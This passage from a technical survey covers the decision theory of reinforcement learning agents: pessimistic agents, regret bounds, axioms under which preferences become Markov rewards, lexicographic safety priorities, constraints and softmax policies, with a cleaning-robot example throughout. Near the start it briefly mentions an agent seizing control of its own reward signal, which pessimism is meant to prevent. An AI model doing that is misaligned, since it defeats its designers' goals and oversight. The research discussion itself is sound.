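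Cohen and Hutter reply informally that people often overlook patterns that are 99% likely to be real, given what they have seen, so an agent with β = 0.99 could exploit these patterns and outperform its mentor. This is plausible, but the safety theorem may need a β much closer to 1. Cohen expects that much less pessimism would be enough to stop an agent from seizing control of its reward signal, though he has only an intuitive argument for this.

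The agent also requires far too much computation to run. Cohen suggests approximating the set of environments with an adversary that searches for a simple environment that fits past observations but in which the agent's plan would do badly. He warns that the safety results might not hold under such approximations.

### Changing plans when information arrives

Al-Najjar and Weinstein's main objection is that pessimists behave strangely when they learn things in stages. Suppose an agent must choose between bets 3 and 4 on Ellsberg's urn. It plans to take bet 4, which is worth 6.67 in the worst case. Before committing, it learns that the ball is not yellow. If it updates each belief separately, its probabilities for black now run from 1/3 to 1. Bet 3 is still worth at least 3.33, but bet 4 may be worth nothing, so the agent switches to bet 3. An agent that foresees this would give up as much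 as 3.33 to avoid the information.

An agent could stick to its plan instead. But then, once it knows the ball is not yellow, its choice between black and red depends on what it would have won on yellow. Al-Najjar and Weinstein compare this to letting sunk costs affect a decision.

Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad* (2009), replies that no theory of this kind can at once allow every attitude to unknown odds, make choices depend only on what can still happen, and ensure that agents follow their plans. In his view, an agent that avoids information still values it, but gives it up to prevent its later self from switching plans.

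He agrees, however, that an agent that neither keeps its plans nor foresees changing them can end up with less in every state. Cohen and Hutter's agent is one example, because it recalculates its set and its policy at every step. The ticket trade that cost the optimistic robot 0.08 works in reverse on a pessimistic robot with the beliefs 0.4 and 0.6. The pessimist buys the ticket for 0.49 before the coin toss. Afterwards the ticket's worst-case value is 0.4, so the pessimist sells it for 0.41. Cohen and Hutter's theorems still hold, because they allow for the recalculation, but they don't rule out such losses along the way.

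### The prior comes back through the set

Pessimism makes the agent less dependent on exact weights because every environment in the set counts equally, but the weights still determine which environments are included. At β = 0.95, any environment with a weight of at least 5% is always included. A weight of 5% is therefore enough for the dogmatic hypothesis about leaving the middle to keep a pessimistic robot there, compared with about 99% for the Bayesian robot. A mentor can refute the hypothesis only by sweeping outside the middle unharmed.

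### Learning with incomplete hypotheses

Cohen and Hutter's guarantees require the true environment to be on the list. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, argue that this is unrealistic in the physical world, which is far more complex than the agent. They relax the assumption by using sets of probabilities. For example, a robot may predict its own movements well but be able to set only loose bounds on what the people around it will do.

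In this framework, a hypothesis M assigns to each action a set of probability distributions over observations, and M is true if the actual distribution is always in that set. The environment can choose a different distribution from the set in every round, based on everything the agent has done, and its choices may be adversarial. Several hypotheses can be true at once.

Write v(M) for the highest average reward per round that some action guarantees under M. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent can calculate them from its actions and observations. Appel and Kosoy bound the regret, which over T rounds is

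T × v(M) − expected total reward

in the worst environment that M allows. They avoid the more common comparison with the best action in hindsight because, in some environments of this kind, that regret must grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

Their main theorem has the form

regret ≤ 2T × D(√(b/T)) + a + 2Tδ

Here b bounds the total error of the agent's predictions, and a bounds the total amount by which they overestimate rewards. Each bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The function D, the "fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient", measures how much reward the agent may have to lose while the hypotheses remain hard to tell apart.

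To make the predictions, Appel and Kosoy simulate a betting market in which each hypothesis is a bettor. The market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays constant. The odds can't keep contradicting a true hypothesis, because its bettor would eventually own more than that total. An extra bettor profits whenever the market overestimates rewards. With 1,000 hypotheses and δ = 0.001, b is at most about 14.5 for any number of rounds. Over a million rounds, a is at most about 5,400, or 0.0054 per round.

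For repeated episodes of H steps with S states and A actions, they obtain a regret of order

H × √(S³AT)

apart from logarithmic factors, where T is now the number of episodes. The best earlier bound grew like T^(2/3). Over a million episodes, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000. The result assumes a limit on the total reward in an episode, and the algorithm is not computationally efficient. Appel and Kosoy leave open whether an efficient algorithm can achieve regret proportional to √T.

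The agent is pessimistic about what the environment will do within a hypothesis, but not about which hypothesis is true. If one true hypothesis guarantees 0.5 per round and another guarantees 0.6, the agent's average reward approaches at least 0.6. Unlike Cohen and Hutter's agent, it has no protection against permanent mistakes, but no mistake is permanent in this framework. Each hypothesis offers the same guarantees in every round, so a robot that falls down the stairs in one episode starts the next at the top.

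## When preferences can be expressed as rewards

The optimistic, pessimistic and strictly maximising agents discussed so far all received rewards that a designer had already chosen. The cleaning robot's owner instead starts with her preferences between days of cleaning, including how much risk of a fall she would accept for a cleaner house. Sutton's reward hypothesis (2004) implies that rewards expressing such preferences always exist, because it equates "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" with maximising the expected sum of a single number received at each step. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the hypothesis among the field's implicit assumptions.

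Bowling and colleagues worked out which preferences make the reward hypothesis true. Their histories contain only observations and actions, because the aim is to derive the rewards from the preferences. The agent's owner ranks all probability distributions over finite histories, without reference to any particular environment.

### A reward that depends on the whole history

If the owner's preferences satisfy the vNM axioms, every history h has a utility u(h). We can then define the reward for a step t after history h as the change in utility:

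r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

When we add up these rewards, the intermediate utilities cancel, leaving the utility of the complete history minus that of the empty one. The reward hypothesis therefore follows from the vNM axioms alone, but almost by definition.

Suppose the owner wants the robot to vacuum one room and mop the other so she can compare the two methods. The robot cleans the kitchen first and then the hall. A day has utility 1 if the robot uses both methods and 0 if it uses the same one twice. Under the definition above, cleaning the kitchen earns a reward of 0. Mopping the hall earns 1 if the robot vacuumed the kitchen and 0 if it mopped the kitchen.

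Here the reward depends on one earlier fact. In general it could depend on everything that has happened, and Bowling and colleagues point out that a bounded agent or observer may be unable to compute it. Most reinforcement learning uses Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest step. Markov rewards can express the owner's preferences only if those preferences satisfy a fifth axiom.

### Temporal γ-indifference

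The owner's preferences can show how strongly she favours one history over another before anyone assigns numbers to them. Suppose she prefers A to B and C to D. If a fair coin toss between A and D is as good to her as one between B and C, then u(A) + u(D) = u(B) + u(C), so her preference for A over B is as strong as her preference for C over D. Tosses with uneven odds can express any other ratio between the strengths of the two preferences.

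Bowling and colleagues use this device to state their axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Write t·A for the distribution A with the step t placed before every history in it. For each step t there must be a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all distributions A and B, the owner is indifferent between these two lotteries:

- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), otherwise B;
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), otherwise A.

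If γ(t) = 1, both lotteries are fair coin tosses. The step t is equally likely in each, so they differ only in whether t comes before A or B, and the owner must be indifferent between them. For other values of γ(t), the axiom means that putting the same step before two histories multiplies their difference in value by γ(t).

The reward formula follows in a few lines. Equal utilities for the two lotteries give

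u(t·A) + γ(t)u(B) = u(t·B) + γ(t)u(A)

Now let B be the empty history, set its utility to zero, and write r(t) for the utility of the step t on its own. Then

u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A)

Applying this repeatedly to a history t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on gives

u = r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃) + …

This is a discounted sum of Markov rewards, with a discount factor that can differ from step to step. Conversely, any utility of this form satisfies the axiom, because u(t·A) − γ(t)u(A) equals r(t) for every A.

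### From the owner's judgements to rewards

Let M be a sweep of the middle and E a sweep of the edge without a fall. Among histories of at most two sweeps of one kind, the owner likes EE best and no sweeping at all least. For each of the others, she names the probability of EE, with nothing otherwise, that would be just as good:

| History | Probability of EE | Utility, if E is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
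| M | 0.263 | 0.5 |
| MM | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| E | 0.526 | 1 |
| EE | 1 | 1.9 |

The rewards are the utilities of single steps, so r(M) = 0.5 and r(E) = 1. Repeating a step t gives u(tt) = r(t) + γ(t)r(t), so the discount factor is γ(t) = u(tt)/u(t) − 1, which is 0.9 for both kinds of sweep. Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that works this way, and the number of comparisons it needs depends only on how many kinds of step there are. The formula fails for a step whose reward is zero, but we can find its discount factor by putting it before a step with a nonzero reward.

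These few judgements determine all the others. For example, ME must be worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 and EM 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.45, so the owner should slightly prefer having the edge swept first. She should also be indifferent between a 10/19 chance of ME with M otherwise and a 10/19 chance of MM with E otherwise, since both lotteries are worth about 0.97. If she values ME the same as an 80% chance of EE, instead of the 74% that these utilities imply, no Markov reward fits her preferences.

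The varying discount factor is useful for events after which nothing else matters. Suppose a fall is worth −5 to the owner, and she doesn't care what happens afterwards. Then γ(fall) = 0, which removes all later rewards from the sum. The end of a game is treated the same way.

The full theorem is that preferences satisfy the four vNM axioms and temporal γ-indifference if and only if some Markov reward r and discount function γ represent them in this way. The rewards are unique up to a positive scale factor. Bowling and colleagues have also written the result in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Most algorithms assume a single discount factor for all steps, which requires temporal γ-indifference to hold with a constant γ. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) adopts this stricter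 version of the axiom.

### Endless histories

The owner's utilities cover only finite histories, but a robot may run forever. Bowling and colleagues therefore compare policies at every finite length. Policy π is at least as good as policy ρ if, from some step onwards, the owner always finds π's results so far at least as good as ρ's. They apply the same rule to sums of rewards, so the theorem holds for policies as well as histories.

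This rule works even when sums grow without limit. If γ = 1 and one policy earns more per step on average than another, its total eventually exceeds the other's and stays higher.

Bowling and colleagues' rule sometimes ranks policies differently from the usual one. With γ = 0.5, a policy that earns 1 at the first step and nothing later has a value of 1, as does a policy that earns nothing at the first step and 1 at every later step. The usual rule ranks them equally, but the second policy's discounted total is below 1 after any finite number of steps, so Bowling and colleagues' rule ranks it lower.

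The rule can also leave two policies unranked. Suppose there is no discounting, and one policy earns 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on, while another earns 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2 and so on. The lead in total reward changes at every step, so neither policy is at least as good as the other under the rule, although the owner can compare any two finite histories. Bowling and colleagues present their rule as one simple option among several.

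### Preferences over what might have happened

Four years earlier, in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) reached almost the same formula from a different starting point. He ranks "prospects" instead of histories, where a prospect is a starting state and a policy to follow from there. His reason is that histories leave out risks that didn't materialise. If the robot sweeps the edge ten times and happens not to fall, it is unclear whether we should judge its lucky result or its risky behaviour. Pitis admits that preferences over prospects are hard to observe, since an agent only ever chooses between those that begin in its current state.

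His main axiom beyond the vNM axioms is dynamic consistency. If the robot will take action a and then follow either policy Π or policy Ω, it must rank the two policies the same way before and after taking a. This excludes the changes of plan that hyperbolic discounting causes.

Before and after the action, the utilities then represent the same preferences over lotteries. By the vNM theorem, one must be a positive multiple of the other plus a constant:

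U(s, a then Π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × expected U(next state, Π)

The constant is the reward, and the multiple is a discount factor that depends on the state and the action. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) uses the same relation as the basis for an axiomatic account of agents that deliberately randomise.

Pitis shows with an example why a single discount factor isn't enough. An agent walks along a cliff forever, on a high, a middle or a low path. It can climb down one level at a time but never back up. The second column below gives utilities that seem reasonable enough. The third gives what follows if we keep the first five and insist on γ = 0.9:

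| Behaviour | Assigned utility | With γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Low path forever | 100 | 100 |
| Start in the middle, climb down at once | 80 | 80 |
| Start high, climb down at once | 70 | 70 |
| Middle for one step, then climb down | 70 | 70 |
| High for one step, then climb down | 60 | 60 |
| High path forever | 50 | −30 |
| Middle path forever | 0 | −20 |

With γ = 0.9, one extra step on the middle path must have a reward of 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2, so staying there forever has a utility of −20. One extra step on the high path must have a reward of 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3, so staying there forever has a utility of −30. This reverses the order of the last two rows, as does every other fixed γ below 1. The assigned utilities fit if a step on the middle path has a reward of 0 and a discount factor of 0.875, while a step on the high path has a reward of 25 and a discount factor of 0.5.

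A fixed discount factor can still rank the best policy first. Pitis proved that for any γ below 1, exactly one reward function gives the correct utility to the best policy and to every policy that departs from it only once. In the example, an agent with γ = 0.9 correctly climbs down at once. The reversal matters only when an agent fails to find the best policy, as agents usually do in complicated environments.

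### Which axiom implies which

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, returned to histories and arranged the possible axioms by strength. They assume an environment whose next state depends only on the current state and action. Their weakest axiom, memorylessness, requires that an identical past never changes which of two futures the owner prefers:

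A ≽ B if and only if t·A ≽ t·B

The argument from the vNM theorem applies again, and gives u(t·A) = r(t) + m(t)u(A) with a positive multiplier m(t).

The second axiom, additivity, also requires the strength of the preference to stay the same, which makes every multiplier equal to 1. Suppose the owner would rather have the kitchen cleaned than the hall in the morning, and the bedroom than the study in the afternoon. Additivity implies that kitchen and bedroom together are better than hall and study, but memorylessness doesn't. For example, the kitchen could have a reward of 1 and a multiplier of 0.5, and the hall a reward of 0 and a multiplier of 1. If the bedroom is worth 5 and the study 4, kitchen and bedroom come to 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5, while hall and study come to 4.

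Path-obliviousness is stronger still, because it requires that only the first and last states of a history count. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh say this suits chess or freestyle swimming but not figure skating, where the performance itself matters. Each state then has a "potential" φ, such as the area of clean floor, and the utility of a history is the potential of its last state minus the potential of its first.

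| Axiom added to the vNM axioms | Utility of step t followed by history h |
|---|---|
| Memorylessness | r(t) + m(t)u(h), with m(t) above 0 |
| Temporal γ-indifference | r(t) + γ(t)u(h), with γ(t) from 0 to 1 |
| Additivity | r(t) + u(h) |
| Path-obliviousness | φ(last state) − φ(first state) |

Path-obliviousness implies additivity, which implies both memorylessness and temporal γ-indifference. Neither of those two implies the other. A multiplier of 1.2 satisfies memorylessness but exceeds the limit that temporal γ-indifference sets on γ. An owner who cares about nothing after a fall has γ(fall) = 0, which temporal γ-indifference allows, but she violates memorylessness because a fall makes her indifferent between futures that she otherwise ranks. Bowling and colleagues state that temporal γ-indifference becomes equivalent to memorylessness if γ(t) can be any non-negative number, but this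 is correct only if zero is excluded.

Additivity is less restrictive than it seems, because ordinary discounting can be modeled as part of the environment. If each step has a 10% chance of ending the interaction, the expected undiscounted sum of rewards equals the sum discounted at γ = 0.9.

### Koopmans's stationarity

The idea behind these axioms is older than reinforcement learning. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, studied endless programmes of consumption with no element of chance. He assumed a form of memorylessness called "stationarity", which means that if two programmes have the same first period, dropping that period and moving the rest forward doesn't change how they rank.

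When outcomes are certain, stationarity implies only that a programme's utility rises with the utility of its continuation, and the relation need not be linear. Adding lotteries makes the relation linear, because choices between lotteries measure how strong preferences are. Epstein (1983) extended Koopmans's postulates to risky choices and derived essentially the formula that Pitis later found.

Koopmans also proved that continuity, stationarity and a few other conditions imply impatience, a preference for having good things sooner, for broad classes of programmes. Bowling and colleagues do not prove impatience. Finite histories don't require it, so their framework can allow γ = 1.

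Epstein assumed that utilities are bounded over all conceivable histories and concluded that discount factors can't exceed 1. Placing a step with a factor of 1.2 before two histories 25 times multiplies the difference between their utilities by about 95, and more repetitions would push it past any bound. Pitis replies that some repetitions can't happen. A chess player can't open with the same pawn move three times in a row, for example, so nobody needs a preference about it. In a variant of his cliff example, the agent slips off the high path half the time and then climbs down. Even with a factor of 1.2 on the high path, trying to stay on it has a finite value of 182.5.

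### Two tasks without a Markov reward

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines the hypothesis by looking for tasks that no Markov reward can express. In the simplest version, a task is a list of acceptable policies in a known environment. A reward expresses the task if all acceptable policies have the same value and every other policy has a lower value.

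Even if the list contains a single policy, a reward function can't always make that policy better than every other. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that one can give a reward of +1 for each action that agrees with the policy and −1 for any other, but this doesn't separate policies that differ only in states the robot never reaches. Suppose the robot starts in the hall, and the only acceptable policy is to stay there and to mop if it is ever in the cellar. Another policy is to stay in the hall and to vacuum if it is ever in the cellar. The robot never enters the cellar under either policy, so both earn the same rewards, and no reward function can make the first policy better.

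This task violates the assumption that preferences between policies depend only on the histories the policies produce. Pitis excludes such preferences with a separate axiom, the "irrelevance of unrealizable actions". The assumption seems reasonable to me only because it makes the owner state her real concern. If she cares about the cellar because someone might carry the robot down there, the environment should include that possibility, and then the two policies produce different histories.

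The second task is the one with the kitchen and the hall, where the owner accepts only the policies that use both methods. Write k for the reward from cleaning the kitchen and l for the discounted reward from cleaning the hall, each with a subscript for vacuuming or mopping. If both acceptable policies are better than both unacceptable ones, their combined value must also be higher:

(k_v + l_m) + (k_m + l_v) > (k_v + l_v) + (k_m + l_m)

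The two sides contain the same four terms, so this is impossible.

These preferences satisfy the vNM axioms but violate temporal γ-indifference. After vacuuming the kitchen, the owner prefers mopping the hall to vacuuming it, so the axiom requires her to prefer mopping when the hall is considered alone. After mopping the kitchen, she prefers vacuuming the hall, so the axiom also requires the opposite preference. Bowling and colleagues discuss only one of these cases, but the contradiction needs both, since an owner who always prefers a mopped hall does not violate any of the axioms.

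Recording what the robot did in the kitchen in each observation of the hall solves the problem. "Mop the hall after vacuuming the kitchen" is then a separate step and can have its own reward. The robot doesn't have to see this record. Bowling and colleagues extend their theorem to a designer who observes more than the agent does, computes the rewards from her own observations, and sends them to the agent already discounted.

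Abel and colleagues drew random lists of acceptable policies, mostly for environments with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting they tried, they found lists that no Markov reward could express. Fewer lists were expressible when the acceptable policies were less alike. Markov rewards also can't express the task "always move in the same direction". Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, add that no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy, because any mixture of optimal actions is also optimal.

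Abel and colleagues gave efficient algorithms that either find a suitable reward or show that none exists. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them. This can't happen if the robot's owner has preferences that satisfy Bowling and colleagues' axioms, because she ranks histories and one reward function reproduces her ranking in every environment.

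### Rewards as a notation

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) suggest thinking of rewards as a language. A reward of 7, like a single letter, means nothing by itself. Rewards gain meaning once we fix how to combine them (for example, into an expected discounted sum) and what the result refers to (for example, a ranking of policies). Two reward functions that produce the same ranking are like two sentences that describe the same event.

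One example is a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours and adds a daily goal of beating yesterday's time. If she rewards herself for each minute gained and ignores each minute lost, she can collect endless rewards by slowing down and speeding up again. If she also subtracts the minutes lost, slowing down and returning to her earlier time earns nothing overall. Her extra rewards are then differences in potential, where a potential is a number assigned to each state. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that extra rewards are sure to leave the best behaviour unchanged only if they take this form.

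The meaning of a reward function therefore depends on what we want it to rank. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the ranking when the interaction never stops, but it can make a long history rank above a short one that the owner prefers. Bowling and colleagues' theorem covers histories of every length, so it lets us change only the scale of the rewards.

Other notations can express other goals. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 of them and found that none was both highly expressive and easy to optimise. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) shows that without the continuity axiom, the same formula holds if each reward is replaced by a list of numbers.

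### Whether the theorem covers universal agents

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extend AIXI to goals other than reward. They mention Bowling and colleagues' axioms but say that such results are typically "based on Markov assumptions" that don't apply to universal agents. This fairly describes Pitis's theorem and Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's, which assume environments with Markov states. Treating each whole history as a state gives any environment Markov states, but a "Markov" reward may then depend on the whole history, which the vNM axioms already allowed.

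Bowling and colleagues don't assume that the environment is Markov. The probability of the next observation can depend on everything that came before, and so can the agent's actions. Only the reward has to be Markov. Their theorem therefore covers the environments that AIXI considers, as long as the probabilities add up to one. Wyeth and Hutter also allow probabilities that add up to less than one, which the theorem doesn't address.

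AIXI's usual goal satisfies all five axioms if its discount factor is constant, because its reward is part of its latest observation and its utility is a discounted sum of rewards. Some versions of AIXI give rewards weights that depend on the time step, such as 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, and so on. Adding a step t at the start delays every later reward by one step. This multiplies the first reward's weight by 1/3 and the second's by 1/2, so no single discount factor γ(t) for the added step fits both.

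Such an agent is still time-consistent by Lattimore and Hutter's condition, because its weights are tied to fixed dates. It also satisfies temporal γ-indifference if every observation includes the date, because the discount factor can then depend on the date and be 1/3 on the first day, 1/2 on the second and 3/5 on the third. If the dates never end, this requires infinitely many possible observations. Bowling and colleagues assume finitely many but expect their results to extend to countable sets.

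The clock and the record of the kitchen both weaken the fifth axiom, as does anything else that adds information to each observation. If every observation included the complete history, any vNM preferences over the histories that can occur would have a Markov reward. How much the axiom restricts preferences therefore depends on what counts as an observation.

Pitis's case for discount factors above 1 is weaker for universal agents. He relied on some repetitions being impossible in a given environment. But a universal agent considers all computable environments, including one where any given step can repeat forever. In that environment, a factor of 1.2 would make the utility grow without limit.

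An owner whose preferences satisfy the five axioms can therefore express them as rewards and give those rewards to a strictly rational universal agent. The agent will rank policies as she would if she shared its beliefs. The theorem doesn't guarantee that those beliefs are sensible, so an agent with a dogmatic prior could have exactly her goals and still never leave the middle of the room.

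## Dropping or restricting an axiom on goals

The cleaning robot's owner might refuse any extra risk of a fall, however much cleaner the house would be. She might want the robot to collect as much dust as possible while keeping its average noise under a limit, or to mop a room only if it vacuumed that room last time. Each of these goals violates at least one of the five axioms from which Bowling and colleagues derived Markov rewards. Some violations are mistakes, but others come from goals that a sensible person could have.

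### Continuity and absolute priorities

Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that if preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence but violate continuity, they still have utilities, but each utility is a list of numbers instead of a single number. The agent compares the first numbers of two lists and uses later numbers only to break ties. Decision theorists call such preferences lexicographic.

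*Beyond Scalar Rewards* extends this result to histories. It adds memorylessness, in a version that allows for events after which nothing matters. Preferences satisfy these four axioms exactly when the utility of a step t followed by a history h has the form

u(t·h) = r(t) + Γ(t)u(h)

where r(t) is a list of d rewards. Γ(t) is a d × d table of multipliers with positive numbers on its diagonal and zeros above it, or all zeros if nothing after t matters. The zeros above the diagonal ensure that a lower-priority part of the future never affects a higher-priority part of the total.

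Hausner's theorem leaves the length of the list open. The paper reduces it to two with an axiom called Safety First, under which one outcome is so bad that any lottery with even a tiny chance of it is worse than every lottery without it. Continuity still holds among the safe outcomes. If the bad outcome is a fall, the first number is minus the probability of a fall. The second is the expected utility, with every history that contains a fall counted as zero. Suppose the owner can choose between three plans:

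| Plan | Chance of a fall | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen only | 0.001% | 5 |
| Kitchen and hall | 0.001% | 8 |
| Edge of the stairs | 0.002% | 1,000 |

She chooses the kitchen and hall. The edge loses on the first number, and the second number separates the other two plans.

In the paper's example, an agent has four steps and faces a 10% chance of disaster whenever it leaves one of three coloured states. From the green state, the agent goes left because left is safer, giving up high rewards on the right. From the red state, both directions are equally safe, so it goes right for the higher reward.

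An ordinary reward can often reproduce such priorities. A penalty of 100 million for a fall ranks the three plans in the table the same way, and for any finite set of plans, some penalty is large enough. But no single penalty works for all lotteries, because under any fixed penalty, a small enough increase in the risk of a fall is worth accepting for some reward. The paper acknowledges that a simpler scalar reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed.

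The case for absolute priority is that some requirements do come first. The paper gives the examples of keeping an AI system inside a sandbox and of reaching a goal before considering how long it takes. Lexicographic agents also satisfy transitivity and independence, so the money pump doesn't work on them.

Under Safety First, the second number matters only when risks are exactly tied. A robot that estimates risks to many decimal places will hardly ever find a tie, so it may stay in its dock all day to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of falling. Safety First also makes the owner indifferent between a fall on the first day and a fall after ten years of good work. If the robot is certain to fall eventually whatever it does, she is indifferent between all policies. The paper concedes that goals that cannot be traded off may be uncommon in practice. A designer who gives up continuity may therefore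 be misdescribing what the owner wants, even though giving it up is not a defect in the agent's reasoning.

Planning remains fairly simple without continuity. The paper proves that in a finite environment, some deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal from every starting state, just as with ordinary rewards. The proof assumes that all diagonal multipliers are below 1. Under Safety First, the multiplier for the chance of a disaster is exactly 1, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover that case. A fixed horizon avoids the problem if the state includes the time.

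### Constraints and independence

A constrained goal also involves several rewards, but the agent maximises only one and has to keep the others within limits. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) suggests that the problems we want to solve are, more often than not, easiest to specify with multiple objectives. An automated taxi, for example, has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use.

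Bowling and colleagues show with four histories that such goals can violate independence. An agent acts twice, choosing L or R each time. It wants the highest expected base reward, provided that the expected second reward is not negative. These payoffs fit their description:

| History | Base reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 10 | −1 |
| LR | 4 | −1 |
| RL | 2 | 0 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

Let A be an even chance of RL or RR, and let B be LL for certain. The agent prefers A, because B breaks the constraint. Now suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent gets its choice or RR:

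| Lottery | Expected base reward | Expected second reward | Meets the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | yes |
| B | 10 | −1 | no |
| A or RR | 0.5 | 0.75 | yes |
| B or RR | 5 | 0 | yes |

The agent now prefers B, although both options changed in the same way. The constraint applies to an average over all possible outcomes, so the chance of RR allows LL without violating the constraint.

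Constrained goals violate continuity too. In their example of this, Bowling and colleagues treat RR as breaking the constraint, which conflicts with their first example, where RR must be able to make up for LL. The payoffs above give an example that works, in which the agent prefers RL to RR and RR to LL. Continuity requires some mixture of RL and LL to be exactly as good as RR. But any chance of LL makes the mixture break the constraint, and RL on its own is strictly better than RR.

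The agent may also need to randomise. Its best option here is to toss a fair coin between LL and RR, which gives an expected base reward of 5, while the best single history that meets the constraint gives only 2. No fixed weight on the second reward reproduces this choice. If each unit of the second reward counts as less than 5 units of the base reward, LL is best, and if it counts as more, RR is best. At exactly 5 they tie, and the agent has no reason to mix them in the right proportion. Bowling and colleagues credit Szepesvári with showing that one generally cannot reduce a constrained problem to a single reward.

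The strongest objection is that the agent may abandon its plan after the coin toss. If it has chosen B and the coin doesn't give it RR, it faces LL for certain. If it then applies the constraint again, it switches to A. The plan was worth 5, but with this switch the agent gets only 0.5 on average. To stick to the plan, it would have to let LL go ahead because the coin could have given it RR.

A defender can reply that in some applications the other outcomes do happen. If a city limits the average emissions of a million taxis, low emissions from one taxi offset high emissions from another, so expected emissions per taxi are a good guide to what the city will get. Such a constraint is a legitimate goal for the fleet. A limit on the average makes less sense for a single robot that can fall down the stairs once, and reversing its preference after the coin toss is a defect.

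### A penalty for variance

Someone who dislikes risk might maximise the mean total reward minus a multiple of its variance. In Bowling and colleagues' example, the agent first receives 0 or 1 at random, and then chooses a further reward of 0 or 1. With a fair coin and a penalty of three times the variance, the possible policies compare as follows:

| Second choice | Possible totals | Mean | Variance | Mean − 3 × variance |
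|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Opposite of the first reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Same as the first reward | 0 or 2 | 1 | 1 | −2 |

The agent does best by choosing the opposite of what it received first. This policy requires memory, so no Markov reward makes it optimal if the state doesn't record the first reward. Bowling and colleagues conclude that the goal violates their fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, and that a larger state solves the problem.

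In this example, a larger state lets an ordinary reward produce the best policy. But no reward on any state can reproduce the agent's whole ranking of lotteries, because the ranking also violates independence. The agent prefers a certain total of 2 to a certain total of 1, since neither has any variance. Mixing each with an equal chance of 1 reverses the preference, because an even chance of 2 or 1 is worth 0.75, while a certain 1 is still worth 1.

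The agent also turns down free reward. After receiving 1, it chooses 0 over another 1, only to match what it would have received if the coin had landed the other way. The maxmin rule of pessimistic agents violates independence too, but agents that follow it never reject an option that gives more reward in every case.

People who want a variance penalty usually have a reasonable motive, such as caution or predictability, but neither requires violating independence. A cautious owner can assign utilities of 0, 1 and 1.2 to total rewards of 0, 1 and 2. She then prefers a certain 1 to an even chance of 0 or 2, and still prefers more reward to less. An owner who has promised a fixed amount can penalise the total's squared distance from that amount. Both goals satisfy the vNM axioms, and both have Markov rewards if the state includes the running total. The variance penalty therefore looks like a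 defect.

### Independence for chance but not for choice

Many reinforcement learning programs deliberately choose at random, favouring better actions. They commonly use the softmax policy, also known as the Boltzmann policy:

π(a) = exp(βQ(a)) / Σ exp(βQ(b))

Here Q(a) is the value of taking action a and continuing from there, and the sum runs over all available actions b. A larger β makes the agent favour better actions more strongly. If β = 1 and two actions have values 1 and 0, the agent takes them with probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.27.

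These programs often add a bonus for randomness. The bonus is H(π)/β, where H(π) = −Σ π(a) ln π(a) is the entropy of the policy, which is zero if the agent always takes the same action and largest if it takes all actions equally often. In the example, the average value is 0.73 and the bonus is 0.58, so the agent values the choice at 1.31. Independence allows the agent to count only the average, and without the bonus it would be better off with only the first action, which is worth 1.

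Pitis proposes a way out of this conflict in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*. He applies the vNM axioms only to chance that the environment imposes on an agent with a deterministic plan. An agent that makes its own random choice is in a different position, he argues, because it can still change its mind. Dynamic consistency then gives the usual relation between the value of an action and the value of the next state. Pitis assumes that this relation still holds when the agent will choose at random in the next state, and adds four axioms about such choices:

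1. Policy IIA: the ratio between the probabilities of two actions depends only on the difference between their values. (IIA stands for "independence of irrelevant alternatives".)
2. Value IIA: the probability of an action depends only on how much value the agent would lose if that action became unavailable.
3. Policy monotonicity: a better action has a higher probability.
4. Value monotonicity: improving an action never makes the choice as a whole less valuable.

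Thompson sampling violates the first of these. Suppose the agent thinks action a is worth 2 or 5 and action b is worth 0 or 4, with all four combinations equally likely. It draws a combination and takes the better action, so it chooses a three times as often as b. If a third action is certainly worth 3, the agent takes it when it draws 2 for a and 0 for b, so it chooses a only twice as often as b.

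The theorem assumes at least three actions and discount factors below 1. An agent that meets the conditions on chance satisfies the four axioms exactly when, for some positive β, it follows the softmax policy and its values are

V(s) = Σ π(a)Q(s, a) + H(π)/β = (1/β) ln Σ exp(βQ(s, a))

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ(s, a) × expected V(next state)

The proof has three steps.

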